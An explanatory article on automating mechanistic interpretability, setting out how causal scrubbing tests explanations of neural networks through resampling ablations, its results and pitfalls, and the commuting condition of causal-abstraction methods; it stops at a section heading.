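# Automating interpretability research: the aims of causal scrubbing and of abstraction-based methods

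## What it would mean to automate the explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on example data. Engineers write the training procedure but not the method that the finished network uses, and they usually do not know what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it from the network's internal calculations. The method can be surprising. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network had learned a procedure built on Fourier transforms, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

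People have done most of this work by hand, usually on networks much less capable than the best of their time. Two lines of research have tried to automate it, and both start by defining precisely what an explanation is. The first is causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. It is a test that a computer can run on a stated explanation. The second line of research treats an explanation as a simplified version of the network's computation. It includes the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers as a foundation for the whole field, and Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* on formalizing abstractions of computations.

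### The network as a graph

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and the network then produces a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations, and they change with the input, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

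Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: to continue "John and Mary went out, and Mary gave the keys to", something has to carry the name "John" forward from the start of the sentence. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time and transform the information already there. Neither kind overwrites earlier results. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components take their input from that total. If h₀ stands for the numbers that represent the input text, and one leaves out some rescaling, the total after layer ℓ is

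h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where Attn and MLP are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP.

A computational graph is a diagram whose nodes are computations and whose edges carry the result of one computation to another. The sum above determines which edges a transformer has. Every output stays in the total, so an edge can run directly from a head in the first layer to an MLP in the last. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) worked with about 32,000 edges even in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards. A network represented this way is called the *model graph*.

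Researchers can choose what to use as nodes. They usually use attention heads and MLPs, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists alternatives, including single neurons and "features", which are patterns of activation that a separate algorithm extracts. Finer nodes allow more detailed explanations but make the graph larger.

A *circuit* is a part of the model graph that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The best-known one, which Wang and colleagues identified, has 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small and handles sentences like the one about John and Mary. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) treats it as the landmark example.

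### How people do the work by hand

Conmy and colleagues describe the procedure that the early circuit studies shared. One of those studies, by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, examines how GPT-2 Small continues the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model correctly continues with a number above 17, since a war cannot end before it begins.

The researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset that brings it out and a metric for its strength. Here the dataset consists of many such sentences, and the metric is the probability of the valid endings minus the probability of the invalid ones. They then choose their units, such as attention heads and MLPs. To find the units that matter, they replace activations one after another with activations from altered sentences that give the model no reason to favour any particular ending. If the metric doesn't fall much, they remove that component or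 connection, and they repeat the process until a small circuit remains.

The remaining components still need an explanation. In this case the researchers proposed that some early components respond to the "17" and that later ones raise the scores of larger numbers. Researchers test a proposal like this with further experiments, revise it, and often repeat the process with different sentences or finer units. Someone may then use the result, for instance to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs or to correct a fault.

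The overwriting is slow because it involves a search over tens of thousands of edges, with at least one run of the model for each test. It requires little insight, though, and is the step that Conmy and colleagues automated. Proposing what the parts do is slow because it depends on judgment. Sharkey and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers rely on intuition, design custom experiments for each idea and stop when they are satisfied. Published papers rarely show more than the last round of this loop. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, add that such an analysis has typically taken several people a substantial amount of time. Researchers also use judgment in choosing which behaviour to study, and they tend to pick behaviours that are simple to define, which makes the method look easier to apply than it is.

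Judgment causes the most trouble in testing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* criticizes researchers for having mostly evaluated their explanations ad hoc. One well-known paper supported its account of a type of attention head with six lines of evidence. Another, on where a model stores facts, altered the neurons in question and observed that the model then behaved as if it believed the altered fact. Both approaches are sensible, but they give no common scale, so readers have to understand the explanation and the phenomenon in depth to judge how good the explanation is. Two years later, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) found that most studies still used ad hoc evaluation.

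An earlier study had labelled one attention head in a small language model a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues found that on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This does not refute the label, since the earlier study concerned a narrower set of sentences. But there is no agreed rule for how often a head must behave as its label describes for the label to be correct.

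Redwood wanted an equivalent, for interpretability, of property-based testing in software. A programmer who has written a sorting routine can state a property that its output must always have (each item is at least as large as the one before it) and let a tool generate hundreds of random lists to look for violations. Nobody has to read the routine or invent the test cases. Passing the test doesn't prove the routine correct, and Redwood concedes the same limit for causal scrubbing, but the test is easy to run and is the same for everyone.

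### Three degrees of automation

In the first degree of automation, a person still has to think of the explanation, and a machine checks it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this reliance on a person's hypotheses a clear limitation of such methods, because researchers who test the wrong ones may never find the structure that is there.

In the second degree of automation, people specify a space of possible explanations and a machine searches it, as in Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC. On the task about the years of wars, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. People still had to work out what those edges compute. *MechRL* (2026) also leaves interpretation out, and uses agents trained by reinforcement learning to do the search.

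In the third degree of automation, the machine does the whole job. *Mechanist* (2026) comes close. Its agents, all running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, propose hypotheses, run experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods, verify the results and try again, but a human still sets the research objective. Jenner asks what interpretability would look like if the aim from the outset were to automate all of it, whereas other projects automate larger and larger pieces of the manual technique. He is willing to accept explanations that no human can follow. There is some reason to start afresh, since Sharkey and colleagues judge that fully automating the current procedures would still not produce satisfactory explanations. If they are right, a shortage of labour is only part of the problem.

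Even the first degree needs a formal definition of an explanation. A program cannot derive an experiment from "These heads compare the two years", although the sentence works for a colleague, who can ask what "compare" means and on which inputs. For a program, the explanation must specify which parts of the network are involved, what quantity each one represents and which inputs the statement covers.

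The search also needs a score, because nearly all of its candidates will be wrong in some respect, and a pass or fail would not show whether the latest change was an improvement. A language model could write explanations in prose without a score, but people would then have to read and judge them, which is the bottleneck that automation is meant to remove. The score must also measure more than accuracy, since a complete copy of the network would be perfectly accurate but useless as an explanation. Jenner therefore also wants an abstraction to be small and to help predict the aspects of the output that people care about.

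### The three parts of an explanation

Redwood's definition starts from a behaviour, which it writes as a function f and a dataset D. The thing to explain is the average value of f over D. Usually f includes both the network and its loss, a measure of error, so that the question becomes why the network makes so few errors on these inputs. An explanation then has three parts:

- the model graph G, which computes f;
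- a *hypothesis graph* I, a smaller graph that is supposed to describe what G does;
- a *correspondence* c, which assigns to each node of I the node of G that plays its role.

The correspondence must match the input of I to the input of G and the output of I to the output of G. No two nodes of I can share a node of G, and wherever I has an edge, G must have an edge between the matching nodes.

The example in Redwood's post is a toy network that receives three numbers. Three of its nodes, A, B and C, feed a fourth, D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second number is, and D checks whether at least one of the two answers is yes. The hypothesis graph has a node for each check, A′, B′ and D′, which the correspondence pairs with A, B and D respectively. Node C and the third number have no counterpart, which under the definition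 amounts to a claim that they make no difference to the behaviour.

The correspondence only records which node goes with which, so the explanation does not specify what a "yes" looks like inside A. It might be 0.9 or −12, or vary from input to input. Some abstraction-based methods also require a translation of the values. The hypothesis does not have to be a correct rule for the task. If the right answer for some input differs from the result of D′, the explanation implies that the network gets that input wrong.

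### Ablation

Ablating part of a network means removing its contribution to see how the output changes. The crudest way is to set the part's activation to zero. Another is to set it to its average over the dataset. *Resampling ablation*, also known as an interchange intervention in the causal abstraction literature, replaces the activation with the value it takes on another input.

In the toy network, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number above 3, so A′ gives the same answer for both. If the explanation is right, one can run the network on (5, 6, 7), replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), and expect the network to do its task as well as before. The two activations may well differ, but the explanation implies that the difference doesn't matter. The same swap is allowed at D, because both inputs contain a number above 3. It is not allowed at B, because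 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. At C, which supposedly does not matter, the replacement can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many permitted swaps as it can at once and measures how much the network's performance drops.

Redwood replaces a part's activations with values from another input, although zeros would be simpler, because of what researchers usually mean by "this part doesn't matter". They mean that the part carries none of the information about the particular input that the behaviour depends on. They rarely mean that the network would work equally well with the part deleted. A value from another input keeps everything typical of the part's activations and breaks only the link to the current input, whereas a zero may be a value that the rest of the network has never received.

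The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives an admittedly artificial example of why it matters whether an experimenter zeroes a module's output or resamples it. A network normally uses modules 1 and 2, but because modules were randomly switched off during training, it has learned to fall back on module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. If the experimenter sets module 2's output to zero, the network uses module 3 instead, performance barely drops, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that module 2 was not being used. A resampled output looks normal, so the network does not switch to module 3, and performance drops noticeably.

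There are good reasons for resampling, but it does not always work best. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. The algorithm recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did poorly when it used activations from other inputs, so the choice of ablation can evidently decide the result.

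### Extensional equivalence

Two procedures are *extensionally equivalent* if they give the same output for every input under consideration, even if they compute it differently. Sorting is the standard example. Quicksort picks one item, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger on the other, and repeats this on each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and their outputs match for every other list of numbers too.

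Redwood's definition relies on this notion in two places. The model graph may be any rewriting of the network that preserves its outputs, which lets researchers split a sum into its terms or group several components into one node. Even a lookup table of every input and its output would qualify, as the appendix points out, though it would explain nothing.

The notion also limits what each node of the hypothesis graph asserts. A single node that sorts a list fits a network that runs quicksort and one that runs mergesort equally well. To distinguish them, the hypothesis has to include the intermediate steps of one algorithm as separate nodes, each matched to a part of the network. In the toy example, one could replace A′, B′ and D′ with a single node that checks whether either of the first two numbers is above 3. The outputs would be the same, but the explanation would no longer cover A and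 B. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that people easily overlook this when a task has an "obvious" algorithm, and assume that a coarse explanation specifies a mechanism when it doesn't.

"Every input under consideration" in practice means every input in the dataset. Suppose the first number in the toy dataset is always a whole number from 0 to 9. A node that checks whether this number is greater than 3 is then extensionally equivalent to one that checks whether it is from 4 to 9, and no experiment on that dataset can distinguish them. They would give different outputs if the number were 12.

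## Causal scrubbing: an automatic test for a stated explanation

Causal scrubbing chooses its swaps recursively. For each activation, the algorithm finds all the inputs in the dataset whose activation should work equally well if the hypothesis is right. It picks one of these inputs at random, then repeats the procedure on the activations that feed into the chosen input's activation, working back to the network's input. Redwood Research likens a hypothesis to a blacklist of interventions, because any swap that the hypothesis does not rule out is allowed.

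### One run, step by step

According to the explanation of the toy network, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of the two is, and C doesn't matter. Each item in the dataset has a label giving the right answer, and the loss compares the network's result with that label. Suppose the algorithm draws (5, 6, 7), labeled "yes", as its reference input.

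1. The algorithm works backwards from the output, so it begins with D. On (5, 6, 7), D′ is "yes". Any other input on which D′ is "yes" will do, and the algorithm happens to pick (8, 0, 4).
2. D needs activations from A and B, which now have to match (8, 0, 4) instead of the reference input. A′ is "yes" on (8, 0, 4), so A can use any input whose first number is above 3, say (9, 4, 1). B′ is "no", so B needs an input whose second number is 3 or less, say (2, 1, 9).
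3. C has no counterpart in the hypothesis graph. Its activation comes from a completely random input, say (1, 7, 3).
4. A receives all three numbers, but under the hypothesis only the first matters to it. It keeps the 9 and takes the other two from another random input, (6, 2, 0), so the network computes A on (9, 2, 0). B keeps its 1 and might run on (3, 1, 8).
5. The network computes D from these three activations, and the loss compares the result with the label of (5, 6, 7).

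D now receives nothing from the reference input. B's answer has changed, since 6 is above 3 and 1 is not. If the hypothesis is right, D should still produce a "yes", because A's answer is enough.

Suppose that A really checks whether the first number is above 6, that this is the correct rule for the task, and that the network always follows it. On (5, 0, 4) the right answer is "no". The hypothesis treats 5 and 8 as equivalent, so the algorithm may run A on 8 instead of 5. D then produces a "yes", and the loss goes up. This experiment follows from the hypothesis and the data, so nobody had to think of it.

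The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results. The average is the *scrubbed expectation*, and the test compares it with the ordinary average of f over the dataset:

E_scrubbed(h, D) ≈ E[f(x)] for x drawn from D

where h is the hypothesis. The closer the two averages, the better the hypothesis has done. At A, the test only checks whether the inputs that A′ groups together are interchangeable, which Redwood admits is a weaker claim than researchers usually have in mind.

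All the unimportant values that feed one node come from the same random input, as the 2 and the 0 did for A, while different nodes get different random inputs. Redwood considered drawing every unimportant value separately. That would be a harsher test, but how harsh it was would depend on how the graph was drawn, since splitting a node in two would add another independent draw. It would also give the network combinations of values that rarely occur together.

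Redwood proves that the procedure is, in a precise sense, as disruptive as the hypothesis allows. Each node of the hypothesis graph still receives each combination of values as often as it would on ordinary data. For example, D′ gets "yes" from A′ together with "no" from B′ at the usual rate. Among all the ways of choosing inputs that preserve these rates, causal scrubbing has the highest entropy, so it preserves no other regularity.

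### Treeification and its cost

The example works only because A, B and C can each run on a different input, whereas in the ordinary network all three share one input. Redwood therefore describes the algorithm using a *treeified* network, in which every path from the input to the output has its own copy of the nodes and of the input. Replacing an activation then means replacing all the inputs upstream of it. If two later attention heads use the output of an early head, the early head appears twice in the tree and can run on a different text each time.

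The algorithm walks through this tree one path at a time without building it in memory, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis graph. For example, a hypothesis graph might have 20 layers of two nodes each, with every node depending on both nodes in the previous layer. Scrubbing a node then requires scrubbing two nodes in the previous layer, each of which requires scrubbing two more. The graph has 40 nodes but about a million paths (2²⁰). An ordinary run would compute each node once and reuse the result, but scrubbing can't because each path has its own randomly chosen inputs.

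Parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out don't branch in this way, since an ordinary run on one random input supplies their activations. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how detailed the explanation is. It may be feasible to test a coarse explanation of a large network but not a thorough explanation of a much smaller one. This is a problem because the method is meant to test detailed explanations.

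### Why not zeros or averages?

An activation's average over the dataset, like zero, may be a value the rest of the network has never received. If a neuron outputs 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, its average is 0, but training hasn't determined how later parts of the network respond to 0.

The effect on the score can then be arbitrary. Redwood imagines a network that happens to predict larger values when one of its modules outputs its average value, even though the module is irrelevant to the examples under study. If the network tends to predict too high on those examples, averaging the module makes the predictions worse, so the module looks important. If the network tends to predict too low, averaging improves the predictions. A related technique, causal tracing, adds random noise to activations. Redwood objects that the noise also takes the network outside its normal range and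 may have no effect on activations much larger than the noise.

Resampling can also test more detailed claims. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that ablations are good at showing which components matter but generally not what information each one processes. Setting A to zero could show that the network needs A, while swapping A's activation only between inputs on which A′ agrees tests whether "above 3" is what the network needs from A.

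### Checking parentheses

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The network has three layers with two attention heads each and handles strings of up to 40 parentheses. Redwood had already worked out by hand how the network seemed to operate, and the experiment tested that explanation. It used only randomly generated strings, which the network classifies correctly 99.99% of the time.

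A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses (the count test) and if, when it is read from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones (the depth test). The hypothesis is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the output, and head 2.1 carries the result of the depth test. The number before the point is the layer, counted from zero. To scrub this hypothesis, the algorithm takes the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from random strings that agree with the reference string on the count test, and the output of head 2.1 from a random string that agrees with it on the depth test. For everything else that feeds directly into the output, it uses values from an unrelated string.

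Redwood reports the results as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the intact network, and L_shuffled is its loss after the researchers shuffle the labels so that they are unrelated to the network's answers. The hypothesis scored 88%. When the researchers added to the hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis, the score rose to 93%.

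They then made the hypothesis more specific by adding two claims. The first is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count test from the string's first position, where head 0.0 has written the proportion of opening parentheses. The second is that head 2.1 gathers a separate depth check from every position.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
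| Three heads carry the two tests | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with the source of the count test | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with a depth check at every position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Redwood expected the scores to fall, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, often several layers deep, and small inaccuracies accumulate. The depth checks were especially fragile. Head 2.1 reacts to a failure at any position, and the scrubbed network gives it up to 40 positions, each from a different string. If just one of them contains a hint of imbalance that the hypothesis missed, the network is likely to answer "unbalanced".

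The evidence for the individual claims is uneven. When the researchers took head 0.0's contribution to the count test from a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. They consider the drop significant, and it does indicate that the head matters, but most of the 88% evidently doesn't depend on the claim about this head.

### Induction in a small language model

In the other experiment, the researchers started with an unsatisfactory explanation and used the score to improve it. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the next token is probably "ley". Language models often make this kind of prediction with *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Redwood studied two induction heads in a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs.

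An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, and copies forward the values from the positions that match best. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before, so the position of "ley" records that "urs" preceded it. At the second "urs", the induction head attends to that position and copies "ley". The query and the value should therefore depend only on the tokens themselves, and the key only on the previous-token head.

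*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses passages of web text ending in tokens for which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on these was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on a different passage. Loss recovered here means the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis closes. A score of 0% therefore corresponds to a model without useful induction heads, and the figures aren't comparable with those for parentheses.

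| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Revision 1 | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Revision 2 | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Revision 3 | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Revision 4 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Many first-layer heads attend substantially to the current token and transform it predictably, and the induction heads may well rely on the result. The researchers had assumed that most first-layer heads play no part. Revision 1 includes these heads' contribution but treats the first-layer attention patterns as fixed averages. Revision 2 lets queries and keys use the last three tokens, since a match on "Durs" is better evidence than a match on "urs" alone.

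Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which an average pattern represents badly. Revision 3 therefore leaves these heads and the previous-token head intact. It recovered 91%, but Redwood was unhappy with it because it explains little about what the heads do. Revision 4 builds on revision 2 and treats three of the heads as attending only to the current token when they supply the queries. This is nearly right, since all copies of a token carry the same information in the first layer. Redwood settled on this version although it recovered five percentage points less.

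The score cannot be the only criterion, since a complete copy of the network would recover 100%. The 86% also supports only a modest claim, because the hypothesis graph was the model graph with some edges removed, and each remaining node passed on its full value. The experiment therefore tested which routes information takes through the model, but gave little evidence about what the model computes along the way.

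The drop to 35% is still informative because it shows that the standard account failed as a whole, even though each part looked passable when tested alone. Some of the researchers behind the best-known paper on induction heads guessed the results roughly correctly beforehand, so specialists already suspected that the account was incomplete. Causal scrubbing measured how incomplete it was and let Redwood compare ways to repair it.

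### What does 72% mean?

The full parenthesis hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, which sounds respectable. But about 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always put the probability of "balanced" at 26% would have a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573

The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, more than twice that of the constant guess. On Redwood's scale, the constant guess would recover about 87%. The hypothesis with position-by-position depth checks recovered 84%, so it also does worse than a constant guess that needs no network, and the hypothesis that recovered 88% does barely better.

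The scale is so generous because the network is extremely confident. With shuffled labels it is wrong on 39% of the strings, and each error adds a large penalty, which puts the zero point at 4.30. Redwood chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses, and guesses unrelated to the labels are the natural case of having explained nothing. It also warned that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and can be negative or exceed 100%.

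In a comment under their results, the researchers acknowledged the comparison with a constant guess and said they should have included it from the start. They still considered the explanation meaningful. Scrubbing preserves the network's confidence, so the scrubbed network makes confident mistakes, and they expected that simply rescaling its outputs would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures give their view some support, since the scrubbed network is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The advantage is real but small, given that the original network hardly ever errs. Another commenter replied that outsiders could not be expected to care about such numbers without extensive justification.

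Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later wrote in a comment on Redwood's main post that his biggest regret about the research was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores, when in fact he was "pretty confused about this". He cited scores of around 20% and 50%, which are lower than the final results in the posts (72% for parentheses and 86% for induction). The higher scores are just as hard to interpret. A score can rank two hypotheses about the same behaviour, but the method doesn't show whether a hypothesis that scores 72% is mostly right with some details missing or has the mechanism wrong.

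### False explanations that pass

In March 2023, Scheurer and colleagues published *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, which tested the method on small programs they understood because they had written them. One program added four digits in a fixed order. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order of the digits, and scrubbed each one.

All 24 hypotheses give the same total, but they disagree about the partial sums. Suppose a node holds the sum of the first two digits, and a hypothesis wrongly describes it as the sum of the first and third. The algorithm then swaps the node's value between inputs that agree on the wrong sum, which makes the final total wrong. The method worked as intended on this task. The correct order had a squared error of 0, against 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the error grew as the hypotheses got more of the computation wrong. Exchanging the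 two digits that the program adds first made no difference, since their sum is the same in either order.

Causal scrubbing failed on a program that was bad at its task. The inputs are the four pairs of bits, all equally common, and the right answer is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The program returns the first bit. The hypothesis that it returns the second bit is false, since the two bits differ on 01 and 10.

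Under this hypothesis, the algorithm can replace an input with any input that has the same second bit. The program then returns the first bit of the replacement, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Input | Right answer | Program's output | Original error | Possible replacements | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00, 10 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01, 11 | 0.5 |
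| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 00, 10 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01, 11 | 0.5 |

The errors average 0.5 both before and after scrubbing. The measured value was 0.51 because of random sampling. Scrubbing destroys all the information the program uses, but the increase in error on 00 and 10 exactly offsets the decrease on 01 and 11. Scheurer and colleagues call this *cancellation* and count it as 100% of the loss recovered. The percentage is strictly undefined here, because the program does no better than it would with shuffled labels, so the formula divides zero by zero.

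Their other example doesn't have that problem. The program receives a list of numbers whose last element is always −1 or 1, and it should return the sum. It returns the sum plus 2, so its absolute error is always 2, against 6 with shuffled labels. The false hypothesis is that the last element doesn't matter. Scrubbing therefore replaces it at random. In half the cases the replacement is the same number and the error remains 2. In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which happens to correct the offset and brings the error down to 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error is 4. The average is

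½ · 2 + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · 4 = 2

and the false hypothesis recovers exactly 100%. This result depends partly on the choice of metric. With squared errors the average would have risen from 4 to 6, and the test would have registered a problem.

Both programs make many mistakes, so scrubbing can improve them on some inputs while harming them on others. Scrubbing can do little to improve a network that is almost always right, so cancellation is less of a concern for the parenthesis results. Scheurer and colleagues make no claim about how often cancellation happens in trained networks. They advise caution with models that do badly on the task, and recommend looking at the loss on each input instead of the average. In the offset example, the average error becomes 1 for lists that end in 1 and 3 for lists that end in −1, when it should be 2 for both. Redwood told them it had begun to look at individual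 losses too.

Redwood used averages because part of what a network does on any particular input may be noise. A test that required the scrubbed network to match every output would also require an explanation of that noise, even for a network with random parameters, which does nothing interesting.

Scrubbing can also make a network look better than it is. In an example of Redwood's, a model must guess the last bit of a hash (a scrambled version of a number), which it cannot compute. In easy rounds a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know", for no points, in hard ones, and averages 0.25 points. The false hypothesis is that the model has the right answer in hard rounds. To scrub a hard round, the algorithm picks a replacement from the inputs that share that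 right answer under the hypothesis. Half of these are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess the same bit, so the scrubbed model earns 10 points in half of all hard rounds. Its average rises to about 2.6 because choosing replacements according to the hypothesis supplies the right answers.

A comment on the post by Scheurer and colleagues helps make sense of all these cases. Causal scrubbing derives one demanding prediction from a hypothesis, that the average will stay the same after all the swaps. This prediction can come true even if the hypothesis is false, but if it fails, the hypothesis is hard to defend.

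### Swaps that the test cannot make

Causal scrubbing misses some errors because the data cannot expose them. The original parenthesis hypothesis left out the check for an opening parenthesis at the start, yet it scored 88%, and Redwood remarks that the score alone would not have revealed the omission. Balanced strings always start with an opening parenthesis, so the feature the researchers had named was closely correlated with the one the heads respond to. The test also misses an error if exposing it would require swapping in an input that is not in the dataset.

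The algorithm has a similar weakness with quantities. It treats two inputs as interchangeable at a node only if the hypothesis assigns them exactly the same value there. If a node supposedly represents a temperature, and every input has a slightly different one, the reference input matches only itself, so the algorithm changes nothing at that node and the claim passes untested. To fix this, Redwood rewrites the activation as a predicted value plus a remainder and swaps the remainders freely. When it did this for the proportion of opening parentheses in head 0.0, the score stayed at 88%.

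Causal scrubbing is also limited to swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Many explanations imply that a certain swap should change the output in a particular way. Causal scrubbing does not test those predictions, but interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score in the causal abstraction literature, includes them.

### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood had hoped for something like a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. It concluded that this was probably unattainable, and guessed that no efficient algorithm could reject every false explanation. Redwood considers explanations of networks defeasible, meaning that an argument can be reasonable given what is known and still be overturned by a later argument.

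The causal scrubbing proposal lets an adversary add details to a hypothesis after someone has put it forward. Each addition forbids some of the swaps that the original hypothesis allowed. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis had missed something, because forbidding more swaps should make little difference to the score when a hypothesis already covers everything that matters.

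The XOR program shows how this could work, and that the adversary needs some skill. If the adversary adds the first bit to the hypothesis for every input, no input can replace any other, and the average error stays at 0.5. The adversary does better by adding the first bit only for inputs whose second bit is 0. The inputs 00 and 10 then keep their own outputs, which are correct. The algorithm can still swap 01 and 11, for an average error of 0.5 on each. The overall error drops from 0.5 to 0.25, which shows that the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

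A puzzling result from the parenthesis experiment suggested the need for such a check. The position-by-position depth hypothesis had at first recovered 77%. The researchers then made it more specific by splitting the information at each position into several terms and drawing each term from a different string. The extra swaps should have done more damage, but the score rose to 84%. The researchers concluded that mixing the strings had diluted the stray hints of imbalance that caused the errors, much as averaging several noisy measurements reduces the noise. They did not accept the improvement as genuine. The more specific hypothesis also implies that drawing all the terms from one string is harmless, so an adversary could demand that and bring the score back to 77%.

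Redwood did not have a complete version of the scheme. A hypothesis may rewrite the network into any graph that gives the same outputs, and the adversary needs the same freedom. The two graphs may then have different shapes, and there is no known way to combine them into one hypothesis that respects both. Redwood called this "a pretty bad problem", because its own explanations relied on such rewriting, and reported that the Alignment Research Center had worked on essentially the same question for some time without solving it. Redwood was also unsure how to reward specific hypotheses over vague ones, beyond the idea of limiting how many swaps each hypothesis may forbid. It expected that explanations surviving such a contest would, by default, be impossible for people to understand.

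## Abstraction-based methods: explanations as simplified computations

Abstraction-based methods run the hypothesis graph as a small program and compare its answers with the network's. The answers should match even after an experimenter changes an intermediate result. Causal scrubbing uses the graph only to decide which inputs can replace each other, not to compute an answer.

### The commuting condition

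In the toy network, suppose that A's activation is the first number minus 3, and B's is the second number minus 3. The nodes of the hypothesis graph only take the values "yes" and "no", so a comparison needs a translation. Here a positive activation means "yes", and zero or a negative one means "no". A function that translates activations into values of the hypothesis graph is an *alignment map*. (The name has nothing to do with aligning AI with human goals.)

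On the input (5, 1, 7), A is 2 and B is −2, or "yes" and "no" in translation. Now an experimenter sets A to −1. One way to work out the consequences is to run the rest of the network on −1 and −2 and translate the result. The other is to translate first. Since −1 means "no", the experimenter sets A′ to "no" and runs the hypothesis graph, where D′ now has two "no" answers and gives "no" itself. If the hypothesis is right, the network's result also translates to "no". Translating and running then *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference:

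τ(run(G, i)) = run(I, ω(i))

Here i is an intervention that fixes some activations in the model graph G, and run(G, i) is the full set of resulting activations. The function τ applies the alignment maps to these activations, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the hypothesis graph I. The hypothesis graph is a *causal abstraction* of the network if the equation holds for every intervention under consideration. Leaving the network alone counts as an intervention, so the two graphs must also agree in normal operation.

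The interventions matter because a false hypothesis can match everything the network does without them. Suppose D actually adds A and B and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive, and suppose the first two numbers are equal in every item of the dataset. Then A and B are always either both positive or both not positive, so D's output matches the hypothesis that it checks for at least one "yes". Now suppose we run the network on (1, 1, 7) but give A the activation it has on (4, 4, 2), which is 1. B is still −2, so the sum is −1 and the network outputs "no". In the hypothesis graph, A′ is now "yes", so D′ is also "yes" and the condition fails.

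Causal scrubbing would give this false hypothesis a perfect score. A′ and B′ agree on every item in the dataset, and scrubbing preserves the combinations of values that each node of the hypothesis graph receives. D therefore never gets a positive number from one and a negative number from the other, which is the only combination that could expose the error.

### From causal models to neural networks

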